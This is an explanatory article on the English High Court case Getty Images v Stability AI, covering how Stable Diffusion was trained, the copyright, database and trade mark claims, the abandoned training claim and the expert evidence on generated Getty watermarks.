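# Getty Images v Stability AI: the UK ruling on Stable Diffusion, copyright and trade marks

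## Getty Images, Stable Diffusion and the rights at stake

*Getty Images v Stability AI* is an English lawsuit about Stable Diffusion, an artificial intelligence (AI) model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Getty Images, a company that licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of copying millions of its pictures to build the model. It also complained that Stable Diffusion sometimes produced new pictures bearing Getty's watermark. The legal publisher Chambers and Partners, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, described the case as the first against an AI developer to reach the English courts.

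Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) on 4 November 2025, and Getty lost most of what remained of its case. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom, so the court did not decide whether such training is lawful there. The judge dismissed Getty's surviving copyright claim, that the finished model was an infringing copy which Stability had brought into the country, because Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce Getty's works. Getty's trade mark claim partly succeeded, over watermarks that some early versions of the model had generated, though the judge called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, reported that in December 2025 she allowed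 Getty to appeal on copyright and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### The two companies

Getty's business dates from 1995 and has grown through mergers and acquisitions, including that of iStockphoto in 2006. It licenses photographs, illustrations, video and audio to newspapers, advertising agencies, banks and other customers in more than 200 countries. Getty Images (2026) reported revenue of $981.3 million for 2025, the highest in its history. Staff photographers take some of its pictures, as do "stringers" whom it pays by the day to cover an event. Getty bought others outright, and many more belong to outside photographers who have licensed them to the company. This mixed ownership complicated the lawsuit, since Getty said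 that more than 50,000 outside contributors had granted it exclusive licences. Five of the six claimants are companies in the Getty group. The sixth, Thomas M. Barwick Inc, is the trading company of an outside photographer who has licensed work to Getty.

Anyone can browse Getty's websites, but every picture there carries a watermark, a translucent grey band bearing the name Getty Images or iStock. The photographer's name appears beneath it on photographs. Only customers who take a licence receive a version without the watermark. Each picture also has its own web address and a caption in the page's code, known as alt text.

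Getty considers its collection especially useful for machine learning because the pictures are good and the captions detailed. In 2023 it launched its own image generator, developed with the chipmaker Nvidia and based on Getty's licensed stock pictures. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes the commercial conflict between image libraries, which live by selling licences and subscriptions, and AI tools, which generate images for free.

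The defendant, Stability AI Limited, is an English company incorporated in November 2019. Emad Mostaque founded it and was its chief executive when Stable Diffusion was released. The method behind the model came from CompVis, a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and Heidelberg University. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Robin Rombach of CompVis and Patrick Esser of the company Runway with leading the work.

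Stability supplied the computing power by giving two CompVis researchers access to a cluster of Amazon's cloud computers outside the UK, under an agreement between Mostaque and Rombach. Rombach joined Stability as head of research only in the autumn of 2022, after the first public release. Getty and Stability later disputed whether Stability was responsible for those first versions.

### How engineers train a latent diffusion model

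Stable Diffusion is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on numbers called model weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network can perform its task. For a diffusion model, that task is to identify the noise that engineers have added to a picture.

Every version of Stable Diffusion in the case was trained on data from LAION-5B, a public dataset that the Hamburg non-profit LAION announced in March 2022. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt text. They downloaded the images and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to discard about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates. The dataset they published is a list of 5.85 billion entries and contains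 no pictures. Each entry gives an image's web address, caption, dimensions and several scores, including an estimate of whether the image bears a watermark.

Getty's websites suited this kind of search because they had an address and a caption for every picture. Pictures taken from them carried Getty's watermark. Stability accepted that at least some of these pictures had been used in training, and admitted for the purposes of the case that one large subset of LAION-5B listed about 12 million of them. Schuhmann and colleagues themselves recommended using the dataset, in its existing state, only for academic research.

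LAION-5B holds only web addresses, so anyone who trains on it must first download the pictures, a step engineers call materialisation. According to Stability, this meant downloading every picture in the chosen subset and storing a copy on Amazon S3, a cloud storage service. During training, the graphics processors retrieved those pictures and held temporary copies in their memory.

A second network, the autoencoder, then compresses each picture into a latent space. In v1.x, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each, which is one forty-eighth as many numbers. This compression was the main advance in the research that led to Stable Diffusion. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels,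 and that training the most powerful of them often took hundreds of processor-days. Much of that computation went on detail that people barely perceive. Their autoencoder removes such detail first, so the diffusion model processes only the substance of the picture.

The training program adds a random amount of noise to the compressed picture. The network receives the result, along with a numerical encoding of the caption, and puts out an estimate of the noise. If ε stands for the noise that the program added and ε̂ for the network's estimate, the aim of training is to make the average of

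‖ε − ε̂(z, t, y)‖²

as small as possible. Here z is the noisy compressed picture, t indicates how much noise it contains and y is the encoded caption. The double bars with the square mean that the program takes the difference between the true and the estimated noise at every point of the grid, squares it and adds up the results. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and goes on to the next pictures.

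Patterns that recur across the dataset shape Stable Diffusion far more than the content of any one photograph. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, each training step for v1.x used 2,048 pictures, and the program combined their effects before it changed any weight. When many pictures push a weight in the same direction, their effects add up, while opposing effects tend to cancel out.

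The same card gives a rough idea of how often the network processed each picture. The first 237,000 steps used LAION-2B-en, the English-language subset of 2.32 billion entries. At 2,048 pictures a step, this stage processed about 485 million pictures, roughly a fifth of the subset, so a photograph's presence on the list does not prove that it was used at this stage. The next 194,000 steps used only 170 million high-resolution pictures, enough to go through all of them more than twice. For v1.2 and v1.3, CompVis trained only on pictures that met several criteria, including an estimated watermark probability below one half.

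### Where copies arise

LAION downloaded pictures to score them. Stability said that copies were also stored on Amazon S3 and held temporarily in the processors' memory. Both sides accepted that training involved reproducing copyright works in this way. All of this copying happened before the model was finished.

Training produces a file of weights. According to Professor Brox, one of the technical experts at the trial, the pictures listed in LAION-5B take up around 220 terabytes, while the weights of v1.x take up 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. The experts agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of billions of training images.

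That arithmetic rules out wholesale storage, but it does not rule out a model retaining a few pictures. The experts also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to a training example. This is called memorisation, and CompVis reported "some degree" of it for pictures that occur more than once in the training data. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* advertised a file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". However, Getty did not contend that the weights contained copies of its works, and the judge found no evidence that the model had memorised any of them.

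### From noise to a picture

Once training is over, the model runs without the training pictures. A user types a prompt, and a text encoder converts it into numbers. The program fills a latent grid with random noise and runs the network on it. The network uses the prompt to estimate the noise, and the program removes part of that estimate from the grid. It repeats this many times, fifty in CompVis's own evaluations, until the grid represents an image that fits the prompt. The autoencoder then turns the grid into pixels in a single pass.

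The starting noise depends on a number called the seed. The same seed and prompt give practically the same picture each time, and a new seed gives a different one. Users can also start with their own picture, to which the program adds noise. The procedure treats a watermark like any other visual pattern, so if a grey band with lettering appeared often enough in the training pictures, the network may draw one, usually garbled, into a scene that no one photographed.

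### Versions, downloads and hosted services

Stability announced Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August 2022, and the public release followed on or around 22 August. The lawsuit concerns the versions below. Getty removed v1.5, an unofficial release from October 2022, from its claim.

| Version | Release | Weights available to download | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 to v1.4 (v1.x) | August 2022 | Yes, from CompVis pages | DreamStudio (v1.4); later Stability's programming interface |
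| v2.0 | 24 November 2022 | Yes, from Stability's pages | Programming interface from 25 November; DreamStudio from about 1 December |
| v2.1 | December 2022 | Yes, from Stability's pages | Programming interface |
| SD XL | April to November 2023 | Yes, except for the first test version | DreamStudio and programming interface |
| v1.6 | Around November 2023 | No | Programming interface |

Stability trained v2.0 from random weights rather than building on v1.x. It also used a different text encoder and a new selection from LAION-5B, which it filtered for sexual content. In December 2022, it continued training from v2.0 to make v2.1, with more data and a looser filter, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). SD XL doubled the width and height of the images to 1,024 pixels. Despite its number, v1.6 came last and used the architecture of SD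 XL.

People could use most of these versions in two ways. One was to download the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and the code from there or from GitHub, a similar site for software. The model then ran on the user's own computer, without an internet connection. Someone with the right skills could alter the code or train the model further on other pictures. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the software developer Willison (2022) saw this as the crucial difference from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E: "they released the whole thing." By releasing the model this way, Stability also gave up much of its control over what users did. The public release included a filter for unwanted images, but users could adjust it, and The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version* described local use as free of content restrictions.

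The alternative was a hosted service, in which the model stays on Stability's computers. Users of DreamStudio, Stability's web service, opened an account, accepted the terms and bought credits. They then typed a prompt, clicked "Dream" and by default received four pictures. Software companies could connect their products to the model through Stability's programming interface (API), which from July 2023 was part of its Developer Platform. In October 2022 the news site TechCrunch quoted Mostaque as saying that DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, who had made over 170 million images. Stability counted more than 200,000 downloads at that time.

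The two routes differ sharply for copyright law. When somebody in Britain downloads the weights, the product of the training enters the country, which Getty called importation. DreamStudio ran on computers outside the UK, so only the prompt and the finished picture crossed the border. A generated watermark, however, looks the same to a British user either way.

### The rights that Getty relied on

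Getty originally sued for two forms of copyright infringement, infringement of database right and registered trade marks, and passing off. A single photograph on its website can be protected by copyright in the picture, database right in the collection it belongs to, and trade mark rights in the name across the front.

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA), the main UK copyright statute, reserves certain acts to the copyright owner, above all copying the work. A person who does one of these acts in the UK without permission commits primary infringement, even without knowing that copyright protects the work. Getty alleged primary infringement in both the copying for training and the pictures that users generated. The Act covers only acts in the UK, so making a copy on a server in another country falls outside it.

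**Secondary copyright infringement** covers later dealings with an infringing copy, such as importing it, distributing it or possessing it in the course of business. The person must know, or have reason to believe, that the copy is infringing. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty relied on this provision to bring a claim over a model trained abroad, arguing that the model's weights were the article and that training the model amounted to making them.

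**Database right** can protect a collection of material separately from any copyright in the items. The right belongs to whoever invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, and another person infringes it by extracting or re-utilising all or a substantial part of them without consent. Part of Getty's case was that the use of Stable Diffusion in the UK re-utilised a substantial part of its database, according to the law firm CMS in *High Court dismisses summary judgment application in Getty Images v Stability AI*.

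A registered trade mark gives a business exclusive rights in a sign for the goods and services listed in the register. Under the Trade Marks Act 1994, another trader infringes by using an identical sign for identical goods or services, or a similar sign where the public is likely to be confused. A mark with a reputation is also protected against uses that exploit or damage it. Getty companies hold three UK registrations for GETTY IMAGES and two for ISTOCK, and objected to these names appearing in watermarks generated by Stable Diffusion.

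**Passing off** is a judge-made rule that protects the goodwill of a business, whether or not it has a registered mark. The claimant must show that another trader made a misrepresentation to customers in the course of trade, and that it damaged the claimant's goodwill or probably will. Getty argued that a generated watermark was such a misrepresentation. By its closing submissions, Getty accepted that this argument would "stand or fall" with the trade mark claim. The judge upheld part of the trade mark claim and did not decide the passing off claim.

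## From the claim of January 2023 to the trial of June 2025: how the training claim fell away

Getty issued its claim on 16 January 2023 and served the details on 12 May, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the courts*. Stability filed its defence at the end of February 2024, as Complete Music Update reported in *Stability files defence in important test case* (2024). By then it had already tried, and failed, to end two of the claims without a trial. Both sides went on amending their cases until weeks before the hearing. In their fullest form, the claims and Stability's main answers were these:

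| Claim | What Getty alleged | Stability's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training (primary infringement) | Stability downloaded and stored Getty's pictures in the UK to train and develop the model | All of this happened abroad, and others made the early models |
| Outputs (primary infringement) | Stability communicated copies to the public, or authorised users to make them | The outputs copy nothing; any copying is the user's act; failing that, the outputs are pastiche |
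| Database right | Stability extracted a substantial part of Getty's database, and re-utilised it through the model | No pictures or captions reached the UK during training |
| Secondary infringement | Stability imported the model, an infringing copy | The model contains no copies and is not an "article" |
| Trade marks | Generated watermarks use Getty's marks | Users produce them, and only by contrivance |
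| Passing off | The same watermarks mislead the public | As for trade marks |

### The pleaded cases on training and outputs

The training claim was the broadest because it covered millions of pictures at once. *Getty Images vs Stability AI*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, sets out Getty's account of the process. Getty alleged that Stability downloaded and stored the pictures, compressed them, added noise in stages and then decoded the noisy versions, making further copies at every stage. The decoding step fits latent diffusion poorly, since training does not need to turn the compressed versions back into pictures.

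The discrepancy mattered little, because both sides accepted that training involved copying. Stability did not rely on the exception for temporary copies, which Taylor Wessing (2025), in its account of the trial, thought unlikely to succeed on these facts. The parties disagreed about where the copying had happened and who was responsible for it.

The output claim at first covered only text prompts. In 2023 Getty added a complaint about the image-to-image feature, in which a user supplies a picture and sets an "image strength" slider. Near the maximum setting, the program adds so little noise that a user who entered a Getty photograph would get much the same photograph back.

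According to Pinsent Masons, which obtained a copy of the defence, Stability argued that a picture made from a text prompt uses no part of any copyright work, and that no particular output follows from a particular prompt. It added that where a user supplies the picture, any copying is "unequivocally an act of the user alone". Getty had obtained some outputs that closely matched its photographs, but Stability said these came from "eccentric and contrived" use, as quoted by Gilbert + Tobin.

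If its other arguments failed, Stability relied on section 30A of the CDPA, which permits fair dealing with a work for the purpose of pastiche. It said that Stable Diffusion's outputs imitate styles or mix elements from many sources, and that the use was fair because each output takes very little from any one work and does not replace that work in the market. This defence fits poorly with Stability's other argument that the outputs use nothing from the training pictures, but a defendant may plead such alternatives. Pinsent Masons pointed out that neither British nor European courts had given much guidance on pastiche, and many lawyers hoped that this case would provide some.

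### Why the location of each copy mattered

The CDPA and database right cover only acts in the UK. Getty therefore had to prove that training or development took place there, as the law firm Freshfields explained in *High Court refuses Stability AI's application for summary judgment*. It made no difference that Stability was an English company or that some of the photographers were British.

Under section 17, copying includes storing a work in any medium by electronic means. Each picture that the training team saved to Amazon's storage service was therefore a copy, but UK law applied to it only if the server was in the UK. Stability said the servers were in the United States. A small batch of pictures saved to a laptop in London could still infringe, even if it played a trivial part in the team's work, which is why Getty later searched so hard for downloads by staff in Britain.

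The Act counts even transient copies as copies, so the temporary copies in the graphics processors' memory also matter. The location of the hardware is again important, and according to Stability, the processors were in the same American data centres as the storage.

Adjusting the model's weights makes no further copies of Getty's works, wherever it happens, since Getty accepted that the finished weights contain none. But the finished weights were the one product of training that later entered the UK, so Getty based its secondary infringement claim on them.

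In a ruling of 1 May 2025, also entitled *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith observed that Getty's pleaded case had always concerned downloading and storage in the UK. Getty did not argue that somebody in London could infringe by directing work on an American server. The presence of developers in Britain was only a reason to suspect that pictures had reached computers there.

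### The attempt to end the claims early

On 28 July 2023, Stability asked the court to dispose of the training and secondary infringement claims before trial. To survive such an application, a claimant needs only a realistic, rather than fanciful, prospect of success. The judge must not hold a "mini-trial" on the documents and must allow for evidence that may emerge later, especially through disclosure, when each side hands over its relevant documents.

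Getty's case that training took place in the UK was weak. Only one paragraph of its claim connected training with the UK, as the law firm Reed Smith noted. In it, Getty asked the court to infer from the presence of Stability's developers in the UK that pictures had been downloaded there, but described no particular download.

Stability's evidence came mainly from Mostaque and Peter O'Donoghue, its finance chief. The judge summarised it in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2023). Mostaque said that Stability had used a cluster of Amazon computers in the United States for all its work on Stable Diffusion, and that he gave Rombach and Esser access to it in late May 2022. Both lived outside the UK. After enquiries by his personnel and legal teams, he was "confident" that no employee based in Britain had worked on the model. O'Donoghue had checked the Amazon billing records. He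 added that the London office had ordinary laptops, without the processors that training requires.

Getty replied by citing interviews Mostaque had given. In August 2022 he had said that people from LAION worked closely with Stability and that some were its employees. He also said the company had "fast tracked" UK residency for programmers from Russia and Ukraine, and in December he said he had brought Ukrainian developers to the UK. They may have worked on other products, but Mostaque did not address the interviews in his second statement, although he had the chance.

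The billing records also showed small charges for data transfers between American data centres and Amazon's London region, and O'Donoghue had "yet to determine exactly what they relate to". Getty's technical expert, Professor Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, said that the data could amount to a large number of images. Getty also pointed to a plan to migrate to Amazon, which suggested that Stability had earlier used other computers. Stability's barrister told the court that those computers were also in the United States, but no witness had said so.

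If work began in late May 2022, it took less than three months to reach the public release, whereas Farid would have expected at least nine. This point seems weaker than Getty thought, because CompVis had published a working latent diffusion model in December 2021, so the team did not start from nothing. The short timeline still cast doubt on Mostaque's reliability as a witness, as did an interview implying that he had been in touch with Rombach since February.

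The judge refused the application on 1 December 2023. She wrote, in a passage that Pinsent Masons quoted, that if this had been the trial, the evidence would on its face give "strong support" to a finding that no training or development took place in the UK. But she could not say that Getty had no real prospect of refuting it. Although Getty's material did not show that any of its photographs had been on a computer in the UK, it showed gaps in Stability's account, which were enough at that stage.

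She listed the matters she expected disclosure and trial to clear up, including when and where development began, what the London transfers contained, which computers Stability used before February 2022, and what the LAION staff, the Russian and Ukrainian programmers and each member of the UK team had done. She also left open whether intangible software can be an "article", a question raised by the secondary infringement claim.

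### Suing on behalf of 50,000 contributors

An exclusive licence from an outside photographer allows Getty to sue over infringement, but the photographer keeps the right to sue too, and both must be parties to the case unless the court agrees otherwise. Getty had more than 50,000 contributors, so adding them all to the case was impractical. It therefore put forward Thomas Barwick's company, the sixth claimant, as their representative, under a court rule for people with the "same interest" in a claim.

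On 14 January 2025, in [2025] EWHC 38 (Ch), the judge rejected this. 8 New Square's *Getty Images v Stability AI [2025] EWHC 38 (Ch)* (2025), a summary by the chambers whose barristers acted for Getty, gives two main reasons. The first is that the class could not be satisfactorily identified, because membership depended on the outcome of the case. A photographer belonged only if they had granted Getty an exclusive licence, and Stability disputed whether the licences were exclusive. The second is that Getty had made no clear proposal for using samples at trial, or for dealing with questions that might need a separate answer for each contributor. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge also thought Stability should have raised its objection sooner.

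As an alternative, she suggested that Getty sue alone, without the contributors. A photographer might then bring a separate claim against Stability over the same pictures. Getty declined to take on that risk at the hearing but changed its position soon afterwards, as Freshfields reported in *Getty v Stability AI* (2025). It promised to cover damages and reasonable legal costs if a contributor sued Stability separately, and to enforce the contract terms that gave it control over such claims. On that basis, the court let Getty continue without the contributors.

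The case was then tried on samples. Getty chose eleven works to establish that copyright existed and who owned it, seven of them photographs and films by Barwick, and seventeen more to illustrate infringement. The parties also sorted the licence agreements into fourteen groups and picked one from each, on the understanding that the court's finding on that agreement would apply to the rest of its group.

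The High Court recorded that, under these arrangements, Stability would not contest the use of the seventeen works in training v1.4, v2.0 and SD XL. Getty therefore no longer had to prove that use, but for its training claim it still had to prove that somebody had copied the works in Britain.

### What disclosure added

Stability handed over about 9,000 documents in November 2024, some with passages blacked out until January 2025. Getty's lawyers finished reviewing them in mid-February. On 4 April, about two months before the trial, they served a new 28-page statement of Getty's case on training and development.

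In a footnote to it, Getty gave up much of the original allegation. It no longer claimed that "Final Training", the training of Stable Diffusion itself on the datasets Getty had identified, took place in the UK. The remaining allegation concerned development, meaning the preparatory work around the model. Getty had found that Stability employed a group known as the DeepFloyd team, three of whose four members lived and worked in Britain. The team is thanked in the published description of v2.0 for creating the subset of LAION-5B on which the model was trained.

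However, a person can compile such a list of web addresses without keeping any pictures, so Getty also argued that the team must have tested its filters on trial batches of images. It said these batches would have ended up on local computers, either through deliberate download or because of the "Notebook" software in which the researchers ran their code. Two members of the team, Daria Bakshandaeva and Mikhail Konstantinov, said in witness statements that they had not downloaded images from LAION datasets or worked on Stable Diffusion.

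In her ruling of 1 May 2025, the judge refused to let Getty add this case. Only 27 working days remained before trial, and Stability would have needed new searches, further witness statements and probably another expert. She also doubted the allegations themselves. No document mentioned the trial batches, although the disclosure searches had included the word "dataset", and she called the idea that they existed but had not come to light "fanciful". The allegations about other UK staff were weaker still. Getty accused two employees of curating training data, but a close reading of the document it relied on showed that they had been working on unrelated datasets for paying customers.

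Getty argued that its original claim had always been provisional, "pending the provision of disclosure and/or evidence". The judge accepted that Getty could not have given details before it saw Stability's documents, but said that it needed to set out its case promptly once it had seen them, and that the provisional wording was no "get out of jail free" card. She allowed Getty to question witnesses about the documents, so its case depended largely on what the witnesses would say under cross-examination.

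### The trial and the abandoned claims

The trial opened on 9 June 2025 with a list of 57 issues. Nineteen witnesses gave evidence over a few days, nine of them for Stability. Neither Mostaque nor Tom Mason, Stability's chief technical officer, was among them. Richard Vencu, a former employee who had worked on the company's training infrastructure, was due to appear, but Stability withdrew him the day before.

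According to Taylor Wessing, the witnesses who did appear were firm that all the work ran on cloud servers outside the UK, and that British computers neither needed to hold the training data nor had the power to process it. But the High Court found that Konstantinov "was not a candid witness", and an IT specialist accepted that his search for the company's UK laptops had been flawed. Gaps like these in Stability's evidence had been enough for Getty in 2023, but at trial Getty had to show that copying in the UK was more likely than not.

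Shortly before closing submissions, Getty abandoned three claims. One was the training claim, which it dropped because it acknowledged that there was no evidence of training or development in the UK. The law firm Taylor Wessing saw no "smoking gun" in the disclosed documents and thought it quite possible that no infringing act had occurred in Britain. It also blamed Stability's poor records, the seven months between disclosure and trial, and the complexity of the facts, since several groups had trained successive versions on different data.

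Getty gave a different reason for dropping the output claim. Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples in evidence, so Getty had in substance obtained what it would have asked the court to order. This is only part of the explanation, because a block on a hosted service doesn't affect copies of the model already downloaded. Taylor Wessing also doubted that the block was much of a victory if it covered only those prompts.

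The claim had other weaknesses. Of the seventeen works Getty put forward, thirteen remained when the trial began, and by the end Stability was disputing Getty's title to nine of those. Some of the photographers conceded that their pictures had little originality, which narrows their copyright protection. None of Getty's examples was a clear case of memorisation. The experts agreed that Getty's photographs had contributed to one output, a picture of Klopp, along with other similar images. It would have been hard to show that such a picture reproduced a substantial part of any single photograph. *A win for AI developers?*, by the lawyers Stait, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), also lists the disputed titles and the lack of support from witnesses among the likely reasons for Getty's decision.

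On 20 June 2025, Getty's side wrote in a letter that the decision to abandon the claims "reflects the impact of oral evidence". The judge quoted this phrase in her ruling of 16 December 2025 on the form of the final order. She understood it to refer to all the abandoned claims, including the one over outputs.

The database right claim fell last because it depended on the training and output claims, which Getty had already given up. The alleged extraction had taken place during training, and the rest of the database claim concerned the outputs. The claims for secondary infringement, trade mark infringement and passing off went forward to judgment.

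### What the court did not decide

The judge declined to consider the abandoned issues, so she did not rule on whether copying pictures in the UK to train a model infringes UK copyright. She also did not decide when a generated picture reproduces a substantial part of a photograph, whether the developer or the user is responsible for it, or whether the pastiche exception applies. Taylor Wessing particularly regretted that she did not rule on contrivance, meaning whether an infringing output counts if only an unusual prompt would produce it. Neither side had been able to estimate realistically how often ordinary users would get an infringing output.

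The judge also made no finding that the training took place abroad. Stability had always said that the work was done outside the UK, but it had not asked for a declaration to that effect, and in discussing the training process she wrote that "accordingly I need make no finding on the point". Elsewhere she wrote that it was "now accepted" that the model's training and development did not take place in the UK, which goes a little further than Getty's acknowledgement that it had no evidence that they did.

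After the judgment, the parties argued over how the order should deal with the abandoned claims. The judge decided to dismiss them because Getty had pursued them "at vast expense" through the evidence and up to closing submissions. Getty's barrister was concerned that people might later mistake the dismissal for a decision on the merits, a practical worry because Getty was also suing Stability in California. The order sealed on 5 January 2026 therefore dismissed the claims "in circumstances where those claims were fought to closing submissions and then abandoned", as CMS reported.

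The training claim was dropped before the judge could rule on it, so one common summary of the case, that the court allowed AI training, is wrong. *AI firm Stability AI wins High Court case against Getty Images*, for example, presents the result as a victory in a case that "tested whether AI developers can lawfully train their models" on copyright material, but the lawsuit was such a test only at the start. The law firm Paul Weiss more accurately told clients that the judgment gave "very little clarity" on whether such training is lawful.

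Getty lost on training in a narrower sense: its claim was dismissed because it could not prove where the copying happened. Tobitt (2025) wrote in the trade paper Press Gazette that Getty had "failed to set a precedent" against training on its images, and explained that it had withdrawn that part of the case. If Getty had found a server in Britain holding the seventeen photographs, Stability would have needed a different defence, because it had already conceded that they were used in training and was not relying on the exception for temporary copies.

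## Which versions Stability answered for, and the evidence on watermarks

With the training and output claims gone, the judge first had to decide which Stable Diffusion versions Stability had released. Stability accepted responsibility for v2.x, SD XL and v1.6, and for v1.x on its own hosted services. It denied publishing v1.x on the CompVis pages of GitHub and Hugging Face.

### Who released v1.x

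Stability helped to create v1.x. It let the CompVis researchers use its Amazon computers, took part in discussions about training, and announced the launch on its website with links to the CompVis pages. Getty argued that Stability would have provided such resources only if the work was for its own benefit. Stability called the investment speculative and said it had received only goodwill in return.

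Getty relied mainly on how Mostaque wrote about the model before the launch. In June 2022 he asked an investor to support "our cutting edge open image model" and told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now". On 26 July he wrote in a group chat that "we" would release the model on the GitHub pages of both CompVis and Stability. Stability had also admitted in its defence that it "launched" Stable Diffusion that August.

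The judge thought people working together would naturally write like this. In another chat, Christoph Schuhmann of LAION described the launch as a cooperative effort between Stability, LAION, CompVis and others, and nobody contradicted him.

The circumstances of the release also suggested that CompVis was the publisher. The Stability page that Mostaque had mentioned was not yet in place in August 2022, and both of the company's announcements linked to the CompVis pages. The licence named "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" as the copyright owners, and neither man was a Stability employee at the time. But when v2.0 came out in November, Stability directed people to "our GitHub", and the licence named Stability as a copyright owner. The judge held that the earlier links only showed people where to find the files and did not make Stability their publisher.

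Stability's help with the development did not make it liable either. Direct liability for infringing copyright or a trade mark falls on whoever does the infringing act. Citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed*, the High Court held that funding, commissioning or procuring someone else's act does not create direct liability. A separate rule makes people jointly liable for a wrong they commit together, but Getty had expressly disclaimed any such claim, as recorded in an order of 28 March 2025. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether Stability shared responsibility with CompVis.

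Getty also asked the judge to count Stability's withdrawal of its witness Richard Vencu against the company. He had taken part in several of the chats, and she agreed that he might have had relevant evidence. But a witness's absence can only strengthen a case that already has some support, and here the documents weighed against Getty's.

This finding removed v1.x from the copyright claim, because Getty's case on importation depended on downloads, which the hosted services did not involve. In the trade mark claim, v1.x remained only for images generated through those services, which were a small share of the total. An *Everypixel Journal* article in Getty's own evidence estimated that 12.59 billion images had been made with all versions of Stable Diffusion and models based on it up to August 2023. It attributed 690 million of them, less than 5.5 per cent, to Stability's official channels.

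### Why the model generates watermarks

The technical experts, Farid for Getty and Brox for Stability, agreed that Stable Diffusion generates Getty watermarks because its training data included pictures that carried them. Memorisation has a similar cause, except that the whole photograph is repeated in the training data rather than just the watermark. The experts thought the watermarked pictures were probably varied, since repeating a single one would have led the model to memorise the entire picture.

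The experts could not say how many examples this takes. They cited a study by Carlini and colleagues, in which models memorised pictures that had between 200 and 3,000 duplicates, but did not know whether the figure for watermarks would be similar.

The chance of a watermark also depends on the prompt, since some prompts produce watermarks frequently and others are unlikely to produce any. A person looking for a memorised photograph can try its original caption, but a watermark has appeared on images with thousands of different captions, so it is harder to predict which words will reproduce it.

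Developers can make a model less likely to generate watermarks by removing watermarked pictures before training. There was no evidence that CompVis did this for v1.1. It filtered the data for v1.2, but Brox did not know how many watermarked pictures remained, and he still expected the model to generate watermarks sometimes. The judge found that Stability's filtering for v2.0 was not entirely successful either.

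Watermarks were a serious problem during the development of SD XL. In February 2023, a participant in an internal Stability chat wrote that they were "in half of the data". On 10 March, another reported that the "alpha" version produced a watermark "every other generation", but that the beta had not yet produced one. By then Stability was removing watermarked pictures, especially Getty's, from the training data. This filtering probably explains much of the difference between the early and late versions in the tests, although the experts agreed that "even the best watermark filter will not be perfect".

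### What Getty had to prove

Both sides accepted that Getty had to prove its case separately for each version, because the training data and filters differed. For each one, it had to show that the model had probably generated at least one Getty Images watermark and one iStock watermark in the UK. One of each was enough because Stability did not argue that the number was too small to matter. In 2023 Getty had agreed not to rely on any prompt that contained its trade marks.

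Stability conceded that v1.x had generated watermarks to a "non-trivial" extent worldwide, but argued that Getty had not proved that any user in Britain had ever received one from any version.

### The two sides' experiments

Farid and Getty's solicitors, Fieldfisher, tried to obtain watermarks from seven versions of the model. Emma Varty, a solicitor at the firm, took captions at random from Getty's American lawsuit and entered them word for word. Farid used ChatGPT to reword captions. Varty also invented prompts, some loosely modelled on Getty's captions and others containing "news photo" or "vector art", phrases that she thought might produce watermarks. Getty relied on the following numbers of watermarked images:

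| Version | Exact captions | Reworded captions | Other prompts | Total | iStock watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| v1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| v1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 22 | 1 |
| v2.0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| v2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 22 | 0 |
| SD XL 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are counts of examples, not rates, so they do not show that v2.1 produced watermarks as often as v1.4. Farid accepted that watermarks became less frequent from one version to the next. None of 2,600 attempts with SD XL and v1.6 produced a watermark. All three iStock watermarks came from prompts containing "vector art".

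Getty's separate tests for its abandoned output claim produced four watermarked pictures from the later models. One, from SD XL, showed the actor Donald Glover, and three, from v1.6, showed the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. One of the Gabba prompts included the words "Getty Images", so Getty could not rely on it. The prompts for the other three pictures were Getty captions, two used verbatim and one reworded.

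Stability ran two experiments of its own, each on v1.4, v2.1, SD XL 1.0 and v1.6. For the first, it drew 1,000 prompts at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts by users of v1.x, and made 4,000 images with each model. None had a watermark. For the second, it used 525 Getty captions that customers had typed into Getty's own image generator, and made about 2,100 images with each model. Farid found two very distorted watermarks in a corner of one image and none in the others.

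The first experiment was too small to show that watermarks were rare in absolute terms. Even if the prompts were representative, finding no watermarks in 1,000 of them would be compatible with a true rate of about three in 1,000. At a rate of one image in 10,000, the 170 million images that DreamStudio users had reportedly made by October 2022 would have included 17,000 with watermarks.

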